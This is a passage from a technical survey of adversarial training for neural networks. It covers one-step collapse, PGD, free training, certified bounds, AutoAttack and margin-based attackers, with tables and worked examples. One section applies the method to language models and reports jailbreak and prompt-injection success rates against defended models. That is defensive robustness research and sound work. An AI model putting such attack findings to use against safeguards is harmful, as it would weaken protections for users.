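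Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy against ten-step PGD, so a run can collapse and still receive the score of a network from before the collapse. Plain FGSM's 37.28% is one such score. By Pan's count, eleven of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed at some point.

Even this selection misses some failures. Two ELLE runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the AutoAttack mean and spread in the table, but the same three runs averaged 47.19% against fifty-step PGD. At least one network therefore withstood PGD but failed under AutoAttack.

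Pan's fix, which follows from the weight-drift account, is to reset the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy against PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none did with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, matching multi-step training with about half the computation.

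On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet the method reached 27.15% and 20.47%, slightly above multi-step training, but the reset never fired there, so these results are due to the penalties. The reset is also sensitive to its threshold. On one seed, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average was contaminated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM because the average drifts along with the weights, and in one run it fired 68 times in 100 epochs.

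Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace the one-step attack with a penalty on the network's response along sensitive input directions, which they compute from the network's weights and its pattern of active units. On MNIST, an epoch takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and the result matches 40-step training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the input's Euclidean length. For larger perturbations, multi-step training performs better.

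On the standard image benchmarks, the best one-step methods now usually avoid the collapse and perform as well or nearly as well as multi-step training. No one has shown that they always avoid the collapse. Pan points out that four runs without one are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. One of Pan's runs without a safeguard also lost its robustness on the test set while its validation accuracy against PGD stayed high, so a reset triggered by a drop in validation accuracy would not have activated.

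## Many gradient steps: projected gradient descent

An attack that takes several small steps, computing a new gradient at each one, can adjust to curvature in the loss that a single long step would miss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced such an attack, the basic iterative method. The method starts at the clean image and repeats the FGSM step with a small step size α in place of ε. After each step it clips every pixel to the legal range and to within ε of its original value.

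Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on the scale of 0 to 255. They took 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 even at the smallest radius, ε = 2, but raising the radius as far as 32 reduced accuracy little further. The iterative attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every radius below 48.

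The first attempt to train on stronger, iterative attacks failed, though such attacks should have improved training. Kurakin and colleagues included iterative examples in their ImageNet training experiments, but the networks did not become robust and lost a good deal of clean accuracy. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models. Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work the following year, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

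### The algorithm

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, is the basic iterative method with a random start. It is called descent because the attack runs gradient descent on the negative of the loss. One round of training on a batch goes as follows.

1. For each example, draw a starting perturbation δ₀ at random from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, gₜ = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y).
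3. Take a signed step and project back into the ball: δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α sign(gₜ), −ε, ε). Clip the pixels to their legal range as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are complete.
5. Update the parameters by the gradient of the loss at x + δ_K, treating δ_K as a constant.

The random start keeps the attack from depending on the gradient at the clean image, which a network can learn to make misleading. Mądry and colleagues run PGD only once per example in each batch because the next epoch will draw a new start.

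Gradients at the data points are usually too small for raw gradient steps to make efficient progress, which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) give in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* as a practical reason for taking signed steps instead. A signed step has the same length however small the gradient is.

Projection moves a point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it, in Euclidean distance. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each coordinate. If ε = 8 and a pixel is 7 above its original value, a step of 2 puts it 9 above, and the projection returns it to 8 above. For an ℓ2 ball, the step is αg/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

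The same loop can search several norm balls at once. At every step, Maini and colleagues compute the best ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps, project each one into its own ball, and keep whichever gives the highest loss. Training on CIFAR-10 with this attack gave 47.0% accuracy against all three kinds of perturbation together. Training with simpler combinations of separate PGD attacks gave at most 40.6%.

Mądry and colleagues cite a theorem of Danskin, which implies that the update in step 5 would follow the true gradient of the worst-case loss if δ_K were the unique maximiser and the loss were smooth enough.

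### Step size and number of steps

On the margin where FGSM failed, m(δ) = 0.2 − 2δ + 2δ² with ε = 1, PGD with α = 0.25 and a start at zero moves through δ = 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The margins there are 0.2, −0.175 and −0.3, and the logistic losses are 0.598, 0.784 and 0.854. The attack produces a misclassification after one step and reaches the worst point after two. It stays there because the slope at 0.5 is zero.

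From most other starts, PGD never reaches exactly 0.5 and eventually oscillates around it. It stays within 0.25 of this worst point, and the margin is at most −0.175 throughout that range. Five steps are enough to get that close from anywhere in the ball, whereas a single step of size 1 from a random start found an error in only 39% of draws.

PGD can still fail if the step size is poorly chosen. With α = 1, it moves from δ = 0 to δ = 1, where the gradient points back, and then alternates between the two points. The margin is 0.2 at both, so even a thousand steps do not find an adversarial example. With α = 0.01, seven steps reach only δ = 0.07, where the margin is still positive.

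For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 (out of 255) and seven steps of 2. The MNIST steps add up to 0.4, which is more than the radius but less than the ball's full width of 0.6, so a pixel that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite one. With a uniform start, this affects about a third of the pixels. This may partly explain why a 100-step attack does better than a 40-step one on the same network.

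### The cost in gradients

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the parameter update, so training with K steps requires about K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. This is about 8 times for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times for MNIST, compared with 2 times for FGSM.

Measured times are a little lower. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report 5,418 minutes for seven-step training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9. The measured times are lower partly because an attack step can skip the gradient with respect to the weights.

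On ImageNet, the extra computation limits PGD training to groups with many machines or GPUs. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which used 53 machines and batches of 1,600 images. Shafahi and colleagues report that the baseline network was trained with ten attack steps per update and kept only 3.1% accuracy against a 20-step targeted attack at ε = 16. A later group used 30 steps per update on 128 GPUs and reached 35.8% accuracy against targeted attacks.

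### The landscape of local maxima

Because the inner problem is not concave, PGD guarantees at most a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues studied how much this matters by running the attack many times from different starting points in the same ball, on both normally trained and PGD-trained networks.

In 20 runs of PGD per image, the loss rose similarly each time and levelled off after a small number of steps. A second experiment used 100,000 restarts on each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, with every run continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. The whole cluster lay at a much lower loss on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

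The runs reached different maxima. The distances between these maxima were close to those expected for two random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Two random directions in 784 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so the maxima were about as unrelated as random points. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so a step along that gradient would have moved away from them.

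Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, training against PGD should protect against every such attack. They compare this with cryptography, where a scheme need only resist adversaries with limited computation. They concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist, but argue that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

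### Network capacity

Classifying every point in a ball around each example correctly is harder than classifying the example alone. For example, a straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the squares around them. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust classifiers to need more capacity, and tested this by varying the size of their networks.

On MNIST they began with a very small network, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and kept doubling its size. Small networks learned to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training at ε = 0.3 they predicted the same class for every image. This can lower the min-max objective. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.3, for every allowed perturbation of every image, while an accurate network that becomes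 confidently wrong under attack can have a much higher worst-case loss.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8.

| Network and training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
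| Ten times wider, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Ten times wider, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Ten times wider, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Both FGSM-trained networks leak labels and have no resistance to PGD, and extra width does not fix either problem. In the PGD-trained networks, extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1, so on this dataset it mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with training for robustness.

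The large MNIST network complicates the capacity argument. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters rescales the image and sets every pixel below a threshold to zero. A robust first layer evidently needs very few filters, so a larger network may help partly by making such a solution easier to find in training. When Mądry and colleagues built these features in by hand, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

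Thresholding may also explain why MNIST is the easier dataset. Most of its pixels are close to black or white, and at ε = 0.3 a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7. A threshold between those values removes most of the perturbation, but colour photographs have no such gap between dark and light pixels.

### Accuracy under attack

Mądry and colleagues tested their largest networks with increasingly intensive attacks. A restart repeats the whole attack from another random point, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run.

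| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8 |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6 |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2 |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8 |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4 |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | None | 0 | 87.3 |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1 |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0 |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8 |

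With ordinary training, the same MNIST network had 6.4% accuracy against FGSM alone. The headline results are the lowest accuracies for each dataset, 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, and stronger attacks have since lowered both somewhat. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

Two further tests help show whether the networks seemed robust only because their gradients were hidden. Seven-step PGD examples computed on an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network left accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for examples computed on the network itself. Examples computed on the network itself normally lower accuracy more, but one-step training on ImageNet had reversed this order. The second test replaced cross-entropy with a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had designed for attacks, based on the gap between class scores. After 30 steps,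 accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8%, slightly higher than after 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, so the mismatch between cross-entropy and margin did not visibly weaken the cross-entropy attack in this case.

### How much restarts can reveal

Every perturbation that PGD returns lies in the ball, so the loss there is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A misclassified perturbation proves that the example is not robust, but when an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search missed a better perturbation (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Only a mathematical bound over the whole ball, called a certificate, rules out the second case.

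Restarts make the attack more likely to find an error in the small network with two hidden units, f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2 max(0, x + 1) − 4 max(0, x − 0.3). In the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the margin peaks at x = 0.3 and falls toward both ends. With small steps, a start below 0.3 leads to the left end, where the margin is still positive at 0.3. A start above 0.3 leads to the right end, where the margin is −0.3 and the network makes an error. A single uniform start misses this error 80% of the time, while twenty starts all miss it only about 1% of the time.

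Restarts work here because the region that leads to the error fills a fifth of the ball. In high dimensions, a wide region can fill almost none of the ball's volume. Suppose, for a 784-pixel image, that the starts leading to a much higher maximum form a box that spans 98.5% of the ball's width in every coordinate. The box fills 0.985⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about seven millionths. There is about a 50% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss it. Real basins are not boxes, but the calculation shows that even 100,000 starts explore very little of the ball.

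One run may not be enough to test an image, even if the losses from different runs fall in a narrow range. On MNIST, adding 19 restarts to the 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the images, a single run missed an error that another run found. When the losses for an image cluster close to the decision boundary, small differences between runs determine whether the attack succeeds.

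In the landscape experiments, the outcome of PGD depended little on the starting point for the networks and images tested. This repeatability makes PGD a much steadier training signal than a single gradient step. The experiments cannot show that the cluster lies near the global maximum. This is not part of the conjecture either, which compares PGD only with other attacks that use gradients.

Some claims of robustness can be refuted without searching for adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured with FGSM only. Once ε reaches 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that image a single label, so its true robust accuracy on ten balanced classes cannot exceed 10%.

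### "Free" adversarial training

PGD computes a gradient with respect to the input, discards the gradient with respect to the weights, and repeats. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that one backward pass can supply both gradients, and built a training method that uses both every time. It goes through each batch m times in a row:

1. Run the network forward and backward on x + δ, and obtain the gradients with respect to the weights and the input together.
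2. Update the weights with the first gradient.
3. Add ε times the sign of the second gradient to δ, and clip δ to the ball.

The final perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the images are different. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of weight updates unchanged, so training takes about as long as ordinary training with the same number of updates.

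This saving makes the inner search less accurate. Each input gradient comes from the weights before their latest update, and the step size is the full ε. On the one-dimensional margin, steps that long would alternate between 0 and 1 and never reach the error. Free training could therefore fail in the same way as FGSM training, and Shafahi and colleagues checked for this with longer attacks and restarts. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8.

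| Training | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | 20-step PGD, 10 restarts (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 45.94 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25 | 45.84 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

Training with eight replays matches the robustness of seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time, with slightly lower clean accuracy. A 100-step attack lowered the m = 8 result only to 46.19%, so the network shows no sign of the collapse that can occur in one-step training. The PGD network in the last row was published by Mądry and colleagues, so its training differed in more than the attack. On CIFAR-100, where Shafahi and colleagues trained both networks, the free method reached 25.88% accuracy under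 20-step PGD, compared with 22.76% for PGD training, and took 780 minutes instead of 5,157.

The comparison was less favourable on ImageNet. At ε = 4, free training with m = 4 took 3,016 minutes on four GPUs and trained a ResNet-50 to 31.8% accuracy against 100-step PGD. Two-step PGD training reached 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 narrowed the gap to 0.3 points but took about 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50, losing much of the time saved. At ε = 2, the free ResNet-50 kept 43.4% accuracy under attack. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had failed at a much larger radius, ε = 16, so the better results are not due to the algorithm alone.

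Whether free training is really free depends on the ordinary training run it is compared with. The ordinary network in the table trained for 13 hours because it followed the same long schedule as the others. Wong, Rice and Kolter object in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that ordinary training can produce a CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes, while the free method took more than 10 hours. Free training remains a standard point of comparison, and *SORA* includes it with eight replays and ten epochs.

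Another method from 2019, YOPO ("you only propagate once"), saves computation by repeating most of the attack steps through the network's first layer only and running the full network less often. Using the same architecture and batch size as YOPO, Shafahi and colleagues measured 48.03% accuracy for free training under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with YOPO's published 47.98%.

### The same loop in language models

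A word cannot be changed into another by small steps, but a language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding, and PGD can perturb that vector or the activations in later layers. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the usual objective. The inner loop searches for perturbations, each within an ℓ2 ball around its token's embedding, that make a harmful answer more likely, and the outer step trains the model to give a safe answer at the perturbed point. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, applied ten-step PGD to the embeddings of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with next-token cross-entropy as the loss. The attack raised the loss by 0.362 in the most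 robust network, compared with 1.642 after ordinary training. To check for gradient masking, Elimadi also required the one-step and ten-step losses to agree within 0.10, and two of the six adversarially trained networks failed. PGD adds a lot of computation to training, as it does for images. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps on hidden activations take about two-thirds of all the training computation. They save about a fifth of the computation by running the attack on a pruned copy of the model.

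Most points in an embedding ball correspond to no real text, and many real attacks lie outside the ball, so robustness to perturbations found by the inner loop may not carry over to actual prompts. In *MixAT* (2025), at least one of a set of text attacks on Zephyr-7B, an open language model, succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, 67.5% after embedding-only training, and 15% when many of the training balls were centred on persuasive rewordings of the harmful request. *SecPO* (2026) found no benefit from the continuous loop against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Across six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after training with embedding perturbations, and 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written attacks.

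## How far the attack falls short of the true worst case

An attacker can sometimes fool a network even when its PGD training loss is low. One possible reason is that PGD hasn't found the largest loss in the ball. With three or more classes, it can also happen because the network correctly classifies the point with the largest cross-entropy but misclassifies another point in the ball. More computation can improve the search, but it can't fix this second problem, which comes from using cross-entropy in place of classification error.

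Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example in which PGD missed a successful attack. They attacked a small convolutional network on an image of a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation PGD found. An exhaustive search of the same ε-ball found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

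### Why exact maximisation is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of a neural network built from ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a) for an input a. No one knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a ReLU unit helps compute

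1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. With n clauses, these outputs add up to n exactly when the choice satisfies every clause.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 0.5 would bring every clause to 1. Katz and colleagues add a device to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but the printed version also accepts 0.5. The quantity x − max(0, 2x − 1) does the job, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends and positive elsewhere. Now define the margin of a classifier as

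n − (sum of the clause outputs) + (sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over the variables).

This margin is never negative. It reaches zero, which counts as an error, exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. The inputs range over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5), so a fast method for finding the smallest margin in a ball would also solve 3-SAT quickly, even if it worked only for networks with one hidden layer.

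An exact search is still possible, but it takes more computation. Each ReLU unit is either off or on, and once a solver fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear and the smallest margin for those states is easy to find. In the small network from before, f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2 max(0, x + 1) − 4 max(0, x − 0.3), with x = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.5, only the second unit changes state inside the interval. An exact search therefore checks two linear pieces and finds the smallest margin, −0.3, on the second.

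With n units there can be 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 units and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their solver could handle these networks because it splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and most units never need to be split. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular trained network may be much easier.

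### Bounds from above

An upper bound on the worst-case loss takes much less computation than the exact value. Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues studied, tracks the whole ball through the network as a box. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and offsets b lie in a box with centre μ and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer applies max(0, ·) to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much work as two forward passes.

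In the small network, the first unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.5. The true minimum is −0.3. The bound is lower because it combines the first unit's value at the left end of the interval with the second unit's value at the right end, and no single input produces both.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses a tighter bound that tracks some of these dependencies. Suppose a unit's input a lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0. The paper lets the unit's output be any value that is at least max(0, a) and at most u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), the line joining the ends of the ReLU curve on that interval. This enlarges the set of possible network outputs but makes it convex, and finding the smallest margin over it is a linear program,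 which can be solved efficiently. For the second unit in the example, the line is 0.2(x + 0.5). The margin is then at least −0.6x, which has a minimum of −0.3 at x = 0.5. The bound is exact here because the worst point is at an end of the interval, where the line meets the ReLU curve. With more inputs and layers, the bound is usually loose.

| Method | Margin | Logistic loss | Loss divided by ln 2 |
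|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from the clean input | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.80 |
| Exact search | −0.3 | 0.854 | 1.23 |
| Convex relaxation | −0.3 | 0.854 | 1.23 |
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | 0.974 | 1.41 |

If a lower bound on the margin is positive, no perturbation in the ball can cause an error, so the example is certified. A negative lower bound does not establish whether such a perturbation exists. At ε = 0.4, for example, the small network is robust, with a worst margin of 0.08. The convex relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.08, which certifies the example, but interval bounds give −0.08, which does not.

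Even a linear program is too slow to solve for every example and every wrong class during training. Wong and Kolter instead use its dual, a related maximisation problem in which every permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They compute one such solution with a single backward pass through a modified copy of the network. Substituting the resulting bounds into the cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which they train the network to minimise.

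The same calculation gives an upper bound on the trained network's adversarial error, and PGD gives a lower bound. Fashion-MNIST, which appears in the table below, is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Data and training | Clean error (%) | Error under PGD (%) | Proved upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, ordinary | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, certified | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
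| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, certified | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| Human activity recognition, ε = 0.05, certified | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |

On the MNIST test set, PGD gives the certified network an error of 4.11%, and the certified upper bound is 5.82%, so PGD understates the true adversarial error by at most 1.71 percentage points. The gap may be larger on other networks, because this one was trained to make its worst case easy to bound. Certified training is also slow, taking about five hours on one GPU for the MNIST network, which Wong and Kolter estimate is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

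Gowal and colleagues found that training with the looser interval bounds gave better networks than training with tighter ones. Training adapts the network until the bound is tight, and the interval bounds take little compute, which allows larger networks and more tuning. To keep training stable, they had to begin with ordinary training and raise ε slowly from zero. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they lowered the proved error from 78.22% to 67.96%, which corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 32%.

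Current work on certified training usually verifies the finished network with a more exact method than the one used in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, uses a verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 come from Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast the network's scores can change. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, an example is certified whenever its clean margin is above Lε.

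### A lower bound on an upper bound

PGD training minimises the cross-entropy at the point PGD returns, which is neither the adversarial error nor a bound on it. The largest cross-entropy in the ball, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the adversarial zero-one loss, but PGD may return a point where the cross-entropy is lower. The PGD loss can therefore be too low to bound the error, as it is for the small network. Even a PGD training loss close to zero does not prove that a network is robust, although it may be good evidence of robustness if stronger searches also fail to find adversarial examples.

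### Stronger attacks

In 2018, stronger attacks broke many published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences with obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking that also affects FGSM training. Wong and Kolter note that many of the defences submitted to a leading machine learning conference that year were broken before the review period ended.

The standard test since then has been AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) lists its four parts. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other, APGD-T, targets one wrong class at a time. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It doesn't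 use gradients, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

In the one-dimensional example, PGD with a fixed step size alternates endlessly between δ = 0 and δ = 1. An attack that halves its step when it stops making progress avoids this and moves to δ = 0.5, the worst point.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. *RobustBench*, the article that introduced it, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the original robustness evaluations. Four of the CIFAR-10 defences on the leaderboard score below 1.5%, close to the 0% of an ordinary network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 in July 2026, the newest from 2024. Their mean accuracy was 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack.

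In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network at the top of the table with 300 million synthetic images. Among the other entries, MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The neural ODE network contains a block that solves a differential equation. In the k-winners network, each layer passes on only its largest outputs.

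| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Strongest known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| An earlier network with MeanSparse | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Certified network | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.64 |
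| k-winners | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse raised the top network's AutoAttack score by 1.57 points, but an attack that replaced the gradient of the added operation with an approximation lowered its robust accuracy to 0.61 points below the original network's. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, so the MeanSparse version is listed as the most robust. Against the neural ODE network, perturbations computed on the network it was built from worked better than AutoAttack. These defences contain unusual operations. For more conventional networks, AutoAttack seems hard to improve on. Where RobustBench also reports results with the MultiTargeted attack, accuracy falls by at most 0.13 points. On Pan's networks, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two APGD attacks had missed.

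Only the certified network has a known lower bound on its robust accuracy. A proof shows that it is robust on 32.24% of the test images, and AutoAttack fails on 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. For the leading network, 73.71% is only an upper bound.

AutoAttack also reverses the ranking of free adversarial training and PGD training. Free training with eight replays had been about a point ahead under 20-step PGD, but its RobustBench entry scores 41.47%, compared with 44.04% for the PGD-trained network. YOPO scores 44.83%, about three points below its published accuracy under PGD. The clean accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones, so the networks may not be identical, but PGD seems to have overestimated robustness more for the two faster methods than for PGD training.

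### When the largest cross-entropy is not an error

Even a perfect search can pick the wrong point if it maximises cross-entropy, as the earlier example with three classes showed, and ten classes allow a wider mismatch. Robey and colleagues compare two possible sets of class probabilities, where the first class is correct. With a shift of 0.01, they are

A = (0.11, 0.09, 0.10, …, 0.10) and B = (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0).

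The network classifies A correctly and B incorrectly. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21 for A and −ln 0.49 = 0.71 for B, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and reports no error.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. If the prediction is right, that probability is at least 1/K with K classes, so the loss is at most ln K. If the prediction is wrong, the probability is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2. With ten classes, a loss between 0.693 and 2.303 can therefore belong to either a right or a wrong prediction, and even an exact search for the highest loss can miss an error. With two classes, the range shrinks to ln 2, so an exact search finds an error whenever one exists.

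Robey and colleagues state that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large while the classification error at the attacker's point is zero. Under these limits, that is possible for cross-entropy only if the number of classes grows. With ten classes, any loss above 2.303 guarantees an error.

Robey and colleagues also show that this choice can arise in an actual classifier, which the two sets of probabilities alone do not prove. Their classifier is linear, with two inputs and three classes, and its scores at (x₁, x₂) are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8, the cross-entropy is largest at the perturbation (0, 0.8), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. The perturbation (0.566, 0.566) gives the scores (0.434, −0.566, 0.566), so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class. The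 cross-entropy is 0.970 at the correctly classified point and 0.920 at the misclassified one. Cross-entropy increases as the correct class's lead over either rival shrinks, so maximizing it here narrows both leads, although overtaking one rival would be enough to cause an error.

### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker and the defender should optimise different functions. The usual min-max objective is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. Cross-entropy is a reasonable choice for the defender, who needs an upper bound on the error, but it doesn't suit the attacker, because raising an upper bound need not raise the error itself.

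Their attacker instead maximises the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class y,

M_j(δ) = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ),

over all wrong classes j and all perturbations δ in the ball. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error. If the maximum is negative, no wrong class ever catches up with the correct one, so the ball contains no adversarial example. The proof takes only these two observations and works for any network. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy at the attacker's point.

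Replacing cross-entropy with a margin removes the mismatch, but it doesn't make exact maximisation any easier, because the 3-SAT construction above already uses a margin. Robey and colleagues write that the attacker can now maximise the classification error directly with first-order methods. For a neural network, however, M_j is still not concave, so gradient steps can stop at a local maximum.

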